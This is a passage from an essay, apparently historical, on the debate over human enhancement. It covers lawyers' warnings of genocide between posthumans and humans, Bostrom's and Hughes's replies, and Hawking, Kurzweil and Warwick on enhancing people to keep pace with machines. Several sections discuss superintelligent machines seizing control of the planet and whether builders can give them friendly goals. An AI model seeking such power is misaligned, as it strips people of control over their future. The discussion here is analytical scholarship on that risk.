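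The survey was informal, and its respondents had chosen both to attend a conference on catastrophes and to fill in the form. They probably worried more than most people, and many had read the same few papers. Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they expected the usual biases in judging risk to have affected the rest. In 2008 no one had a track record of forecasting such events to check the guesses against.

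## The view that genetically enhanced people would threaten the rest, and the transhumanist reply

Bostrom's 2002 list of disasters did not include genetically enhanced people. In the same year, three lawyers at American universities warned that inheritable changes to human genes could lead to genocide, and asked governments everywhere to outlaw such changes. Transhumanists replied over the next few years. Both sides argued mostly from history and from their views about the basis of human rights.

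### The lawyers' case

George Annas, who chaired the health law department at Boston University's School of Public Health, gave an early version of the argument in a lecture at Emory University in February 2000. The published text, *The Man on the Moon, Immortality, and Other Millennial Myths* (Annas, 2000), covers a thousand years of conquests, from the Crusades through the Spanish invasion of the Americas to the Second World War. Annas noticed that the killers had usually persuaded themselves that their victims were less than human. Pizarro claimed to be conquering Peru for the glory of God. In the 1940s the Allies called the Japanese "monkey men", and the Germans called Russians and Poles "sub-humans".

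Annas saw the human rights movement as the world's response to this habit. The judges at Nuremberg and the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights started from the premise that all humans share the same dignity. He thought this dignity came from what distinguishes humans from other animals. In his view, anyone who alters human nature therefore puts both human rights and the belief in equality at risk.

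Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, gave the argument its best-known form. Lori Andrews taught law in Chicago, and Rosario Isasi was a fellow in Annas's department. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Once scientists can clone people, some will try to alter the cloned cells to make "better" children.
2. If they succeed, a new species or subspecies will emerge, the posthumans.
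3. Human rights get their meaning and their force from membership of the human species, so the two groups would lack the common ground that now protects the weak from the strong.
4. The posthumans will probably regard ordinary humans as inferior, even as savages, "fit for slavery or slaughter".
5. Ordinary humans may see this coming and kill the posthumans first.

They concluded that species-altering experiments were potential weapons of mass destruction and that an unaccountable genetic engineer was "a potential bioterrorist". They thought this argument had received the least attention of those against cloning and inheritable changes.

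The possibility of a first strike is the most persuasive part of the argument. Each side only has to suspect that the other might attack and that waiting would make things worse, so the posthumans needn't be hostile. The first enhanced people would also be few and very young, so for some time they would be the ones in danger. Annas had this in mind in 2000, when he cited H. G. Wells's story about a sighted man in a valley of blind people. The man expects to become king, but the inhabitants regard his eyes as a deformity that surgeons should remove.

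In 2000 Annas proposed banning only changes that would take a person out of the species, such as wings, gills, or an artificial chromosome that prevented its bearer from having children with an ordinary human. For better memory, immunity or strength, within the range that some people already have, he asked only for international oversight. Two years later he and his co-authors proposed banning any pregnancy begun with a deliberately altered embryo. The argument about slaughter between species supports only part of this much wider ban, since a child with a slightly better memory would not belong to a new species.

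A footnote to the lecture helps to explain the change. Annas pointed out that couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can discard the affected embryos and implant a healthy one, so enhancement would be the only real purpose of editing. He already thought that this might lead us to prohibit all germline modification. The 2002 article also makes a democratic argument that doesn't depend on any forecast of violence: no scientist or corporation has the moral right to redesign humans, because the decision concerns everybody on the planet.

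### A genetic upper class

Annas and his co-authors took their picture of two human species from Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton. In *Remaking Eden* (1997), Silver imagined the United States in 2350, when a tenth of the population, the "GenRich", carry synthetic genes and run the economy, while the "Naturals" do the low-paid work. The two classes gradually stop intermarrying and eventually can no longer have children together.

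Silver did not offer this as a reason for a ban. According to Annas and colleagues, he thought the technologies were unstoppable, though not necessarily desirable, because parents who pay for early education would also pay for early genetic enhancement, and clinics would sell it to them. His scenario could happen without a dictator or a mad scientist. Campaigners against genetic engineering expected the market to produce the same result. The Center for Genetics and Society (CGS, 2002) warned of enhanced elites who would acquire "the attributes of separate species".

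Paying for genetic enhancement may divide people more deeply than paying for schooling does. Annas quoted the legal scholar Maxwell Mehlman, who argued that genetic enhancement could destabilise liberal democracy because it would be expensive, would have large effects on several basic traits at once, and could pass to the next generation. Rich parents today often have unremarkable children, which limits how long a family can keep its position through ability alone. Inheritable enhancement would weaken that limit.

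Francis Fukuyama worried less about violence than about the loss of belief in equality. Citizens of a democracy differ in intelligence, beauty and skill, yet each has the same vote and the same rights. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama based this equality on "Factor X", the human quality that remains when we set aside everything accidental about a person. He thought it came from human nature as a whole rather than from reason, consciousness or any other single trait, so he distrusted anyone who proposed to improve human nature one piece at a time. Thomas Jefferson had denied that some people are born with saddles on their backs and others booted and spurred to ride them, and Fukuyama feared that genetic engineers might make this true.

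This danger could arise even if enhanced people never agreed to act together. They might obey every law and still stop believing that unenhanced people should have an equal say in making them. Fukuyama's view is therefore harder to refute than the forecast of genocide, but it is also harder to say what evidence would support it.

### The handbook's answer

Bostrom replied in the 2003 version of the Transhumanist FAQ, at first without naming anyone. He began by agreeing with the lawyers about history, writing that human society is always at risk of some group deciding that another is "fit for slavery or slaughter", the lawyers' own phrase. But modern societies, he argued, have responded with laws and with institutions strong enough to enforce them, and these work even though citizens differ widely in ability. Peaceful countries contain many people with serious physical or mental disabilities,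 and many others who are unusually strong, healthy or clever. Bostrom saw no reason why adding some enhanced people to this already wide range should tear society apart.

Bostrom then questioned the idea of two species. He thought it more likely that people would choose different enhancements in different amounts, producing a continuum that overlapped with the unenhanced. There would then be no clear group of "the enhanced" to make a pact against "the naturals". He pointed out that the tallest 90% of the population could, in principle, unite to kill or enslave the shortest tenth, but don't. He took this to suggest that a well-organised society can survive even though it contains many possible coalitions capable of exterminating everyone else.

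He cautiously called a war between the enhanced and the rest "not necessarily the most plausible outcome", a phrase compatible with a fairly high chance of one. He also accepted that discrimination against modified people, or in their favour, could become serious. He recommended addressing it with a climate of tolerance, stable democratic traditions and a wider rule of law between countries.

Two years later he repeated most of this almost word for word in a bioethics journal article, *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005), where he named Annas, Andrews and Isasi as his opponents and also objected to their language. Bostrom agreed that engineered weapons are a serious threat, but thought it unhelpful to describe treatments that improve health or lengthen life in the language of bioterrorism. A government can regulate germs strictly and still allow medicine. His objection to the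 rhetoric is fair, but it doesn't address the lawyers' main reasoning, because they had called the experiments weapons on account of the conflict they might cause.

### Essence, dignity and "human-racism"

After Fukuyama called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea, Bostrom (2004) replied in *Transhumanism* that Fukuyama's argument rested on three assumptions: that there is a unique human essence, that only beings who have it can deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would remove it. Bostrom doubted that such an essence exists, because the human gene pool is always changing, but he granted it for the sake of argument.

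He argued that rights can't require a human essence by imagining a visitor from outer space with consciousness and a moral sense like ours. We would surely not deny her moral standing just because she belonged to another species. Fukuyama could answer by defining the essence broadly, as the capacity for moral agency. But enhancement would not damage that capacity, because a person with a better memory and a longer life can still tell right from wrong.

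This is a good philosophical argument, but it doesn't remove Fukuyama's political worry, because people may stop believing in equality for bad reasons. Some probably would once an inborn difference was large and easy to measure, even if the arguments for equal rights were still good.

In the 2005 paper Bostrom separated the fear that posthumans would harm others from the fear that becoming posthuman would itself be degrading. The second fear was mainly Kass's. He predicted that mankind would end up as "a contented cow" and referred his readers to *Brave New World*. Bostrom replied that the people in Huxley's novel are not posthuman, because their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them and their minds are weaker than ours. He concluded from the novel that governments should have no power to impose one genetic plan on everybody.

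He also distinguished dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as a special excellence of character, which people have in very different degrees. He thought posthumans could have both. He took Fukuyama to fear that granting new beings full moral status would take it away from others, such as infants or people with mental disabilities, as though the total amount of respect were fixed. Bostrom called this a "conservation law of moral recognition" and said that it lacks empirical support. Western societies have extended full status to men without property, women and non-white people without having to take it away from anyone else.

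James Hughes, a sociologist and a leading member of the World Transhumanist Association, replied much less politely, accusing Annas and Andrews of "human-racism" in *Humanism for personhood* (2004). The FAQ had already used a similar phrase for the view that moral status depends on species, but Hughes built a political programme on it. He argued that the capacity for thought, feeling and conscience is what matters in a human life, and that a person's genome is no more relevant than sex or skin colour. Opponents of emancipation had once claimed that women and Africans were biologically incapable of equality with white men. Hughes wanted citizenship for every person, "ape, human, posthuman, or machine".

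The insult was unfair to Annas in one respect, since he feared for modified people as well as ordinary ones. In their draft treaty, he and his co-authors expressed concern that others might deprive modified people of their rights. But Hughes did find a weakness in his argument, because if the problem is that the law might not recognise posthumans, legislators could amend the law.

### Whether species membership ever grounded rights

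Annas could cite the Universal Declaration of 1948, which refers to the equal rights of "all members of the human family", and the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty of 1997 that restricts any intervention in the human genome. *Heritable human genome editing*, an article on the basis of human rights, describes the traditional view that international law protects the genome's integrity and forbids germline intervention. Governments adopted these genome rules about fifty years after the Declaration, in response to genetic engineering. The rules show that governments took the idea seriously, but they are poor evidence that human rights had always rested on the genome.

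The Declaration's first article gives a different kind of reason when it describes human beings as "endowed with reason and conscience". The article uses membership of the human species to determine who has rights, and mentions capacities to describe those people. In 1948 there was no need to choose between species and capacities as the basis for rights.

Earlier history poses a problem for Annas, because belonging to the human species has not been enough to secure rights and has not always been necessary for having them. Slave-owners in the Americas had children with the people they enslaved, so they can hardly have doubted that both belonged to one species, but this did not protect the enslaved. All of the conquests in Annas's lecture were also wars between members of the same species. Courts have also given rights to things that are not human, and Annas himself complained that the law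 has endowed the corporation with eternal life and limited liability.

A defender of Annas could argue that these cases support his view. If people can commit genocide against others who are biologically the same, they might do so more readily when the difference is real. Past conquerors had to invent their victims' inferiority, and opponents could show that the claim was false. That reply would not work against a posthuman who really was more intelligent. We would have to persuade him that intelligence doesn't matter to rights, which would be harder because he would benefit from denying it.

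The species rule also has a practical advantage over Hughes's, because it covers a newborn baby and a man with severe dementia without either having to pass a test. Hughes quoted John Locke's definition of a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself", which a newborn cannot do. Tests of capacity have a terrible record, which includes the Nazi programme to eliminate so-called "useless eaters", mentioned in Annas's lecture. A posthuman who accepted Hughes's principle might also set the required level of thought higher than Locke did, and too high for us to qualify as persons.

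Bostrom avoided most of this by proposing only to add new members to the moral circle, and by setting aside hard cases such as fetuses and late-stage Alzheimer's patients. A law could protect every human being and any nonhuman person as well. Nothing in Annas's argument rules this out, and it seems better than either side's official position. But it would protect us only if the powerful obeyed it. Annas was predicting how people would behave, while Hughes, and Bostrom in his answer to Fukuyama, were mostly arguing about what justifies rights. Showing that posthumans ought not to enslave us doesn't show that they won't. To argue that they won't, the transhumanists had to rely on the FAQ's claims about institutions, height and the continuum.

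### The comparison with height

Height is a convenient example for Bostrom because it confers little power. A man at the tenth percentile is only about 5% shorter than the average man. Tall people have few if any common interests, do not see themselves as a group, and would gain almost nothing from enslaving the short. The comparison shows that being able to form a murderous coalition is not enough to produce one, which refutes the crudest version of the fear. It is weaker evidence about a group whose shared trait is what wins conflicts.

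Bostrom's example also reverses the proportions, since his imaginary aggressors are 90% of the population, whereas Silver's GenRich are 10%. The more relevant case is a small, capable group facing a large one, and Annas's own examples suggest that the small group can sometimes dominate. Pizarro seized the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. His advantages were steel, horses and surprise, and smallpox had reached the Incas before him. None of these came from superior genes, but a group that was much better at inventing weapons might gain similar advantages.

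Bostrom was right that laws can work among people of unequal ability, but they may work only if the inequality stays within limits. Thomas Hobbes thought that people were roughly equal by nature because even the weakest could kill the strongest, by trickery or by joining with others. He argued that this gave everyone a reason to accept a common authority. Chess champions and weightlifters have the same reason as everyone else to fear the police. If some citizens could outwit any police force, they would obey the law only as long as they wanted to.

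A modest improvement in memory or health falls far short of this, and most people in the debate expected modest improvements first. The comparison with height is fair enough for such improvements, but it weakens as the gap in ability grows, and Bostrom did not say at what point it would fail.

### What a continuum requires

Whether enhanced and unenhanced people would form a continuum also depends on the size of the gap between them. Suppose each group's IQ scores followed the usual bell curve, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the enhanced averaged 15 points more, about 62% of the two curves would overlap. At 30 points the overlap would be 32%, and at 60 points less than 5%. Nobody in 2003 knew how large a gain was possible. With large gains, a continuum would exist only if many people had partial enhancements that put them between the two groups.

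That in turn depends on price. Annas and colleagues dismissed equal access as "pie in the sky" in a world where, by their figures, fewer than a tenth of people had contemporary medical care and more than forty million Americans had no health insurance. Transhumanists also wanted wide access, and Bostrom gave it as a main reason for the movement's existence. New technologies usually get cheaper, and poor countries might one day have embryo clinics, as they now have mobile phones.

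However, someone who buys a phone late can get the current model, while a person keeps the germline changes made at conception. If a treatment takes twenty years to become affordable, the poor miss it for most of a generation, and by then the rich may be giving their children something better. Drugs, implants and treatments for adults would not have this problem. Bostrom's continuum is therefore more plausible if enhancement comes in many forms, as he expected, than if it comes mainly through embryos, as the lawyers feared.

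Even a perfect continuum between enhanced and unenhanced people wouldn't guarantee peace. Skin colour varies continuously, yet governments have drawn lines across it and assigned each person to a side. To do this, they needed a political reason to divide people and a rule for sorting them. A genetic test or a clinic's records would work far better as a rule than skin colour did.

Another part of the FAQ fits badly with the prediction of overlap. Bostrom suggested that the ideal society might let people form secluded communities, either to keep traditional ways of life or to experiment with new ones, though he recognised that this would have to be balanced against outsiders' security. If many unenhanced people joined such communities, they would marry among themselves and live under their own rules, and the continuous range would split into separate groups.

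### Two later reassessments

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher in New Zealand, at first defended enhancement. In *Liberal Eugenics* (2004) he argued that if parents may improve a child's abilities through upbringing, they may also do so through genes, provided that the state doesn't tell them which children to have. In *Humanity's End: Why We Should Reject Radical Enhancement* (2010), he attacked the proposals of four people, including Bostrom and Hughes. By "radical" he meant raising human abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans.

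Agar still accepted moderate enhancement, so he had not adopted Kass's position. Some of his new objections were that the enhanced themselves might lose experiences that human beings rightly value. He also thought that if only some people had radical enhancements, posthumans could end up tyrannizing humans. This is close to Annas's fear, although Agar had no objection to altering embryos as such, and it places the danger where the comparison with height no longer holds. His distinction between moderate and radical enhancement has a weakness, because moderate gains in each generation may add up to a radical one, and no single generation would have an obvious reason to stop.

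The political scientist Daniel McIntosh thought that both sides had overlooked competition. His paper *The Transhuman Security Dilemma* (2010) starts from a standard idea in international relations. When a state arms to defend itself, its neighbour can't be sure that the weapons are only for defence and arms in response, so both end up less secure than before. McIntosh expected enhancement to follow the same course. A government might not want cleverer officers or soldiers who need less sleep, but it would worry about a rival that had them. Firms and what he called "super-empowered individuals" would face similar pressure.

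McIntosh criticised the opponents of enhancement for underrating these pressures. He thought the transhumanists had too much faith in reason to see that choices which are rational for each state might lead to catastrophe for the world. He considered it "virtually certain" that attempts at regulation would fail, citing a 2004 survey of stem cell research rules in thirty countries, no two of which had the same system. Such disagreement does not make failure certain, and McIntosh himself reports that the superpowers slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. A genetic arms race would also be very slow, since a country that altered embryos would have to wait about twenty years for them to become adults.

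His argument still exposes a gap in the FAQ's reply. Bostrom relied on institutions with the power to enforce their laws, but such institutions are weak between states. In the wars McIntosh described, enhanced people would fight on both sides for their own states, rather than as one species against another. Ordinary people would be in danger because governments had more capable servants and more to fear from each other. This could happen without a pact among "the enhanced", so the argument that such a pact is unlikely doesn't address the danger.

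### The exception for a being that could take over the planet

Bostrom ended his FAQ answer with a case that his reassurances did not cover, in which someone intends to create, "or turn themselves into", a being with such enhanced capacities that it could take over the planet, alone or in a small group. He did not think this was imminent, but he could imagine superintelligent machines raising the concern within a few decades. He thought the creator of such a being would be obliged to ensure that it had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies. He also thought a superintelligent machine should have friendliness to humans as its top goal, and that its builders should have to make a strong case beforehand that launching it would be safer than the alternatives.

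He needed the exception because his reassurance depended on the police and the courts being stronger than any offender, and on the most capable people being too numerous and too varied to act as one. A being that could defeat every government would not fear the courts, and a single mind would not need to form a coalition, so other people's safety would depend on what that being wanted.

The same reasoning had led those who feared machines to focus on goals, so the FAQ's answer about posthumans ends with a single reference, to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. The exception depends on the gap in power, whatever the being is made of. It therefore covers the egoistic upload from Bostrom's 2002 paper, but the ordinary argument about laws and tolerance still applies to a clever child with edited genes.

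The duty to secure humane motives is hard to carry out for both AI and enhanced people. Programmers can at least try to specify a goal, but parents who choose genes for intelligence have no such way to choose kindness, and their child will form its own purposes. Someone who tried to make himself superhuman would have to vouch for his own character, and a psychopath would be very unlikely to admit the problem. Bostrom repeated the exception in 2005 but didn't explain who would check a person's motives. He added only that people should distinguish this science-fiction scenario clearly from gradual improvements in health and ability.

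The roboticist Hans Moravec had already suggested a limit on enhancement, based on power rather than on species, as Annas's was. In a 1999 book that Annas quotes in a footnote, Moravec worried that transformed humans "of arbitrary power and little accountability" might trample the planet, deliberately or by accident. He would have let people become healthier, stronger and more intelligent within broad biological limits, but not use machinery to match the robots. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up legal standing as a human, accept a severance payment and leave the Earth. It is unclear how anyone would keep such a being from returning.

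In this one case, Bostrom and Annas agreed on who should bear the burden of proof. Annas wanted anyone who proposed to alter the species to show beforehand that it was safe, and Bostrom asked the same of anyone who proposed to launch a superintelligence. They disagreed about when this requirement should begin. Annas would have imposed it before the first altered embryo because, he argued, nobody could say where the process would stop. Bostrom would have waited for a being that could take over the world, and he did not say how anyone would recognise one in time.

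## The view that people should be enhanced to keep pace with machines

Annas and Bostrom disagreed over whether enhanced people would endanger everyone else, but other writers wanted enhancement as a defence against machines. They expected machines to overtake unenhanced people and wanted people to improve quickly enough to stay in charge. The physicist Stephen Hawking became the view's most famous supporter in September 2001, largely because newspapers reported that he had recommended enhancement when he had probably only mentioned it.

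### Hawking's answer and what the newspapers made of it

The German magazine *Focus* asked Hawking which was more likely to succeed mankind, robots with superior artificial intelligence or "an artificially evolved human super race" made by genetic engineering. He replied that genetic engineering would let us make our DNA more complex and improve the human race, but only slowly, because each change would take about 18 years to show its effect. Computers, by contrast, doubled their speed and memory every 18 months, and he saw "a real danger" that they would become intelligent and seize control. He urgently wanted direct connections between brains and computers, so that computers would add to human intelligence "rather than be in opposition".

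Hawking did not name a winner, but he plainly thought machines would get there sooner. He called only the brain link urgent.

Press coverage reversed the emphasis of Hawking's answer. *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I.* (Associated Press, 2001) opened with the claim that humans would have to improve through genetic engineering, and mentioned the brain link only near the end. The next day, British papers ran *Hawking: it's time for GM people* (Carrell, 2001) and *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking* (Paton Walsh, 2001). Paton Walsh also wrote that computers double their performance every month, which would make them a thousand times better in ten months instead of fifteen years. IT World Canada's report was closer to Hawking's answer because it included both the 18-year wait and the brain link.

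Sue Mayer of the research group Genewatch told Paton Walsh that it was naive to think genetic engineering would help us stay ahead of computers. The story left out the best reason for agreeing with her, which Hawking had given.

Even the Extropians, who had debated such ideas for a decade, relied on the news reports. One member of their mailing list wrote that Hawking was advocating human-machine hybrids. Molloy (2001), in *Re: Hawking on AI dominance*, cited the Associated Press story in reply and said that Hawking evidently favoured genetic engineering. Molloy lamented that Hawking had failed to notice how much faster machines would develop. Zero Powers (2001), in the same thread, advised Molloy to think twice before dismissing Hawking's ideas.

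On 14 September, Amara Angelica of KurzweilAI.net, the website of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, posted a correction to the Extropians' list. *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) included the question from *Focus* and Hawking's original words, which the website had requested from him. She concluded that Hawking had recommended brain connections to avert a takeover, with genetic engineering as a longer-term measure, and she blamed the confusion on translation from English into German and back.

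Translation can't explain the whole discrepancy. Several reports quote Hawking as saying that we should follow the genetic road "if we want biological systems to remain superior to electronic ones", but nothing in the words he supplied to KurzweilAI.net corresponds to that sentence. An editor at *Focus* may have added it, or Hawking may have given the website a shorter version than he gave the magazine. The correction also suited Kurzweil, who called it "more in line with my thinking than what was reported".

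Still, Hawking repeated the corrected version almost word for word in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything* (Highfield, 2001), a *Daily Telegraph* interview published that October. In his question, Highfield still assumed that Hawking thought genetically modified humans were necessary, although he added that Hawking did not approve of them. Hawking had predicted in January that human genetic engineering would happen "whether we want it or not", according to a news report that the campaign group GMWatch reposted in *Hawking wants GM humans*. The newspapers had presented this prediction as advice.

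He held to the comparison for years. The Oxford Martin School's *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* reports that he gave the *Financial Times* the same figure of 18 years. He also told the BBC that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

### Kurzweil's case for merging

Kurzweil's (2001) *Response to Stephen Hawking* appeared before the correction, so it addressed Hawking's views as the newspapers had reported them. Kurzweil agreed that machines would overtake biological humans but thought genetic engineering was a hopeless defence. He argued that altering embryos would be "absurdly slow", because machines would surpass the human level before the first engineered generation grew up. Gene therapy for adults would avoid that wait, but people would still think with neurons. Kurzweil wrote that electronic circuits were 100 million times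 as fast as the connections between neurons, and that the brain has no port for downloading knowledge quickly.

He also noted that the genome holds about 800 million bytes of information, or about 23 million once the repetitions are removed, which made it smaller than Microsoft Word. The genome gives only a loose wiring plan, and the brain organises itself through experience. He concluded that the brain's basic architecture is fairly fixed and that tinkering with genes would not overcome its limits.

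The size of the genome is weak evidence for that conclusion, since a small change to a short program can have a large effect. In his later book, Kurzweil himself attributed much of our advantage over other primates to a genetic change that enlarged the cortex. His point about the speed of neurons is better, because arranging neurons more cleverly would not make them faster.

Kurzweil proposed linking brains to computers with nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells. They would enter the brain through its capillaries, without surgery, and communicate wirelessly with neurons in many places at once. He expected them to add trillions of connections to the hundred trillion we have. Nobody had built such a device, and he relied as evidence on laboratory demonstrations that electronics and neurons could exchange signals.

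He also conceded that even nanobots would keep people level with artificial intelligence for only a couple of extra decades, until about the middle of the century. He accepted Moravec's forecast that a hybrid brain would end up 99.999…% nonbiological, so that the biological portion "becomes pretty trivial".

Kurzweil (2005) set out this case in full in *The Singularity Is Near*. He argued that biological intelligence has an effectively fixed capacity, while the machine intelligence inside our heads would at least double in power every year. At that rate, machines that began by doing 1% of someone's thinking would do more than half of it after seven years and 99.9% after seventeen. Kurzweil expected the nonbiological part of our intelligence to dominate in the 2030s and put the Singularity in 2045. He forecast that the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more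 powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

Kurzweil did not regard this as defeat, because "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". They would descend from human thought and carry on human civilisation. He also expected computing to spread through our surroundings, bodies and brains, so there might be no separate population of machines to compete with. His view depends partly on his definition of humans as the species that goes beyond its limitations. On that definition, humanity could survive in a world with no biological people in it. The definition leaves open whether our grandchildren will be alive and have any say in what happens.

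In a set of questions and answers about the book, the questioner asks what would protect us from a pathological AI, and Kurzweil replies, "A yet more intelligent AI". When the questioner objects that this one might be unfriendly too, Kurzweil answers that the more advanced civilisation has always prevailed, then refers to a later chapter for his strategy. If the most intelligent side always wins, the outcome depends on what the most intelligent mind wants, which is the problem Yudkowsky had been working on since 2000.

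### Warwick and the people who stay human

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, had started from the same fear. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) warned that humanity's dominance would soon end and that the future belonged to machines. His answer was to become partly a machine himself. In an essay quoted in DW's *The Weird Metamorphosis of Kevin Warwick, World's First Cyborg* (2002), he called being born human "an accident of fate" that people have the power to change.

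Warwick's book *I, Cyborg* (2002) describes the experiments. In August 1998 a surgeon put a radio tag in his arm, and for nine days the doors and lights in his department responded as he approached. In March 2002 surgeons connected an array of electrodes to a nerve in the same arm, and Warwick used the nerve's signals to control a robotic hand. He also wore a baseball cap with ultrasonic sensors, which sent pulses into the nerve when he came near an object. After six weeks of practice he could use the pulses to find his way around the laboratory. That June his wife Irena had electrodes implanted too, and the couple exchanged pulses that worked like a crude Morse code.

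Otto (2008), in *Dreaming of Cyborgs, Sex, and Catastrophe*, contrasted these results with Warwick's hopes of better memory, thinking in many dimensions and communication by thought alone. He accepted that the research might help people who are paralysed or blind. But the radio tag would have worked just as well in Warwick's hand, and sending a few pulses down a nerve falls far short of sharing thoughts. The electrodes were in his arm, so the experiments tested a new sense and a new means of control but did not change his intelligence.

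Warwick was unusually frank about what would happen to people who refused implants. He told Scientific American that they would become "some sort of subspecies" and said, "Just like we have cows now, so we'll have humans in the future." He also doubted that enhanced people would treat the rest kindly. Interviewed by Boran in *Where man and machine will meet*, he asked why augmented humans should listen to ordinary ones, and said this could split society.

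Annas had offered almost the same forecast as a reason to prohibit altered humans. Warwick treated it as a reason to become one.

### The argument and its weak points

Hawking, Kurzweil and Warwick disagreed about methods and about how welcome the result would be, but the defence they offered has three premises:

1. Machines will become more intelligent than people who have not been enhanced.
2. Whoever falls behind in intelligence loses control.
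3. Enhancement can narrow the gap without costing us our human values.

The first premise has held up best of the three, though Hawking cited only the speed and memory of computers to support it. That evidence was incomplete, because a faster computer running the same program just gives the same answers sooner. Kurzweil tried to fill the gap by predicting that scientists would work out how the brain thinks and copy its methods. Others expected a longer wait. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". His objection is about the date, and a later date would give people more time to enhance themselves.

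The second premise is too simple. Laws can hold among people of unequal ability, as Bostrom argued against Annas, at least until someone can defy every authority. If somebody could build a machine that reliably pursued what is good for us, we might fall far behind it without coming to harm. Enhancement is therefore at most one of two possible defences, and its supporters would have to show that it is easier than giving a machine good goals.

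Even if the second premise is true, it also applies between people, so enhancement protects only those who get it. Kurzweil answered that technology becomes cheap. He estimated that a new device took about ten years to go from expensive and working badly to nearly free and working well, and he expected that delay to fall to two or three years by about 2025.

The growth rate he gives makes this less reassuring. If the power of an implant doubles every year and poor people always have what rich people had ten years before, rich people's implants are about a thousand times as powerful. With a three-year delay, they are eight times as powerful. Eight times the computing power may not mean eight times the intelligence, but it is a dangerous lead by the standard that Kurzweil and Hawking applied to machines.

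The third premise is the weakest, and Kurzweil supplied much of the evidence against it. In a mind that is 99.999% machine, the machine part does nearly all the thinking, so its goals matter far more than those of the remaining neurons. Someone would have to design that part to share its owner's goals. This is much the same task as designing a Friendly AI, and connecting the computer to a human brain doesn't make it easier. If the biological part kept a veto over every decision, it would slow the whole system to the speed of neurons, and a machine with no biological part would be faster. Kurzweil never said how a merged mind would avoid both problems.

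Hawking assumed that a computer connected to a brain would help it, but the computer can also send signals that override the brain's own. Doctors use deep-brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease, and some of these devices detect the activity that comes before a tremor and override it with an electrical charge. In Warwick's words, the artificial brain's job was to "out-think the human brain". The patient wants this, but a stranger who gained access to a similar implant might use it for something else. Warwick repeated a story that, after his operation, eleven patients with scars on their wrists at a Moscow psychiatric hospital claimed to have implants that did strange things to them. Otto thought their delusion showed a shrewd understanding of the experiment, because they had noticed how vulnerable a cyborg would be to outside control.

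Biological enhancement avoids most of these difficulties because a person with better genes still thinks with a human brain, though that alone does not guarantee human values. But Hawking and Kurzweil both thought this method too slow. The quicker method puts more of the mind in the machine, which tends to leave humans with less control.

### Later versions of the view

The philosopher Mark Walker broadened the case in "Ship of Fools" (2009), where he argued that becoming posthuman is civilisation's best chance of avoiding extinction. Walker could grant that creating posthumans is dangerous and still recommend it if the alternatives are worse. That comparison is hard to check because nobody has good estimates of either risk. Civilisation would also have to survive with only ordinary people running it until posthumans existed.

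Kurzweil has kept to his position, and his publisher still presents him as a prophet of the merging of human and artificial intelligence. Elon Musk has given a reason close to Hawking's for his brain-implant company, Neuralink, and has described its long-term aim as a kind of symbiosis with AI. The company's first volunteers were paralysed people who used the implant to move a cursor, which is much closer to the link for stroke victims that Vinge proposed in 1993 than to anything in Kurzweil's book.

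Yudkowsky sees a different purpose for enhancement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence and suggest augmenting human intelligence so that smarter people might solve the problem of building it safely. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to promote germline engineering, has made a related case for raising the intelligence of future children.

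In this version, enhanced people need only be better than present researchers at one very hard problem. They don't have to outperform machines, and they can keep their biological brains. Kurzweil's objection that genetic enhancement is slow then affects how long the halt must last. If the smarter researchers are to come from altered or selected embryos, governments would have to keep superintelligence from being built for at least twenty years while those children grew up.

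## The views that replacement would be no loss and that the danger was unreal

Kurzweil accepted Hans Moravec's forecast of a hybrid mind and wanted people to survive the arrival of superintelligent machines, if only as the small biological part of that mind. Moravec thought people could step aside altogether, like parents whose children outlive them. Jaron Lanier and Dale Carrico rejected the alarm because they doubted that anyone would build such machines, and they thought the talk about them was already doing harm.

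### Moravec's mind children

Moravec built robots at Carnegie Mellon University and made his case in *Mind Children* (1988). He borrowed an idea from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that the first living things were clay crystals. On this theory, the crystals used organic molecules, which eventually replaced the clay as the carrier of heredity. Moravec expected human culture to replace DNA in the same way. People already pass on much of what they know by teaching and writing, and he thought machines would one day be able to carry on the culture without us. He predicted that the machines would work for us for a time and then seek their own fortunes while we "silently fade away".

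In *Robot* (1999), Moravec added a timetable, with machines as clever as lizards by 2010, mice by 2020, monkeys by 2030 and humans by 2040. He expected people to retire comfortably on taxes from robot companies, while those who wanted more could become machines. He thought a person was a pattern rather than a body, so a copy that preserved the pattern would preserve the person, and some of our successors would be former humans.

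The comparison with children leaves out a good deal. Parents accept that their children will outlive them because they would die anyway, and their children don't cause their deaths. Parents also pass on a human brain and spend years raising the child, while a machine has only what its builders and its experience put there. Bostrom's solar-system calculator would also count as our child if having made something were enough.

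Moravec expected the robots to resemble us, since people would build them in their own image and companies would sell only the ones that pleased their customers. That is a reason to expect agreeable robots while there are customers, but it gives little reason to expect them among machines competing with each other in space, where Bostrom's argument about the fate of hobbyists would apply.

Moravec also treated the outcome as more or less inevitable. A reviewer in The New Atlantis objected to this way of arguing, which he called a "rhetoric of extinction", in four books on human enhancement, including one by Hughes. Readers first learn how much the technology will help the disabled, and later that resistance is futile because somebody else will build it if "we" don't. The reviewer replied that helping the disabled presupposes a norm of health, and that the same norm could justify refusing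 to go beyond it. He also complained that the journalist Joel Garreau, who wrote one of the books, imagined hell only as the result of technology going wrong, and hardly considered that its success might be hellish. This criticism applies even more to Moravec, because most people would fear the success of the plan in *Mind Children*.

### De Garis and the war over building them

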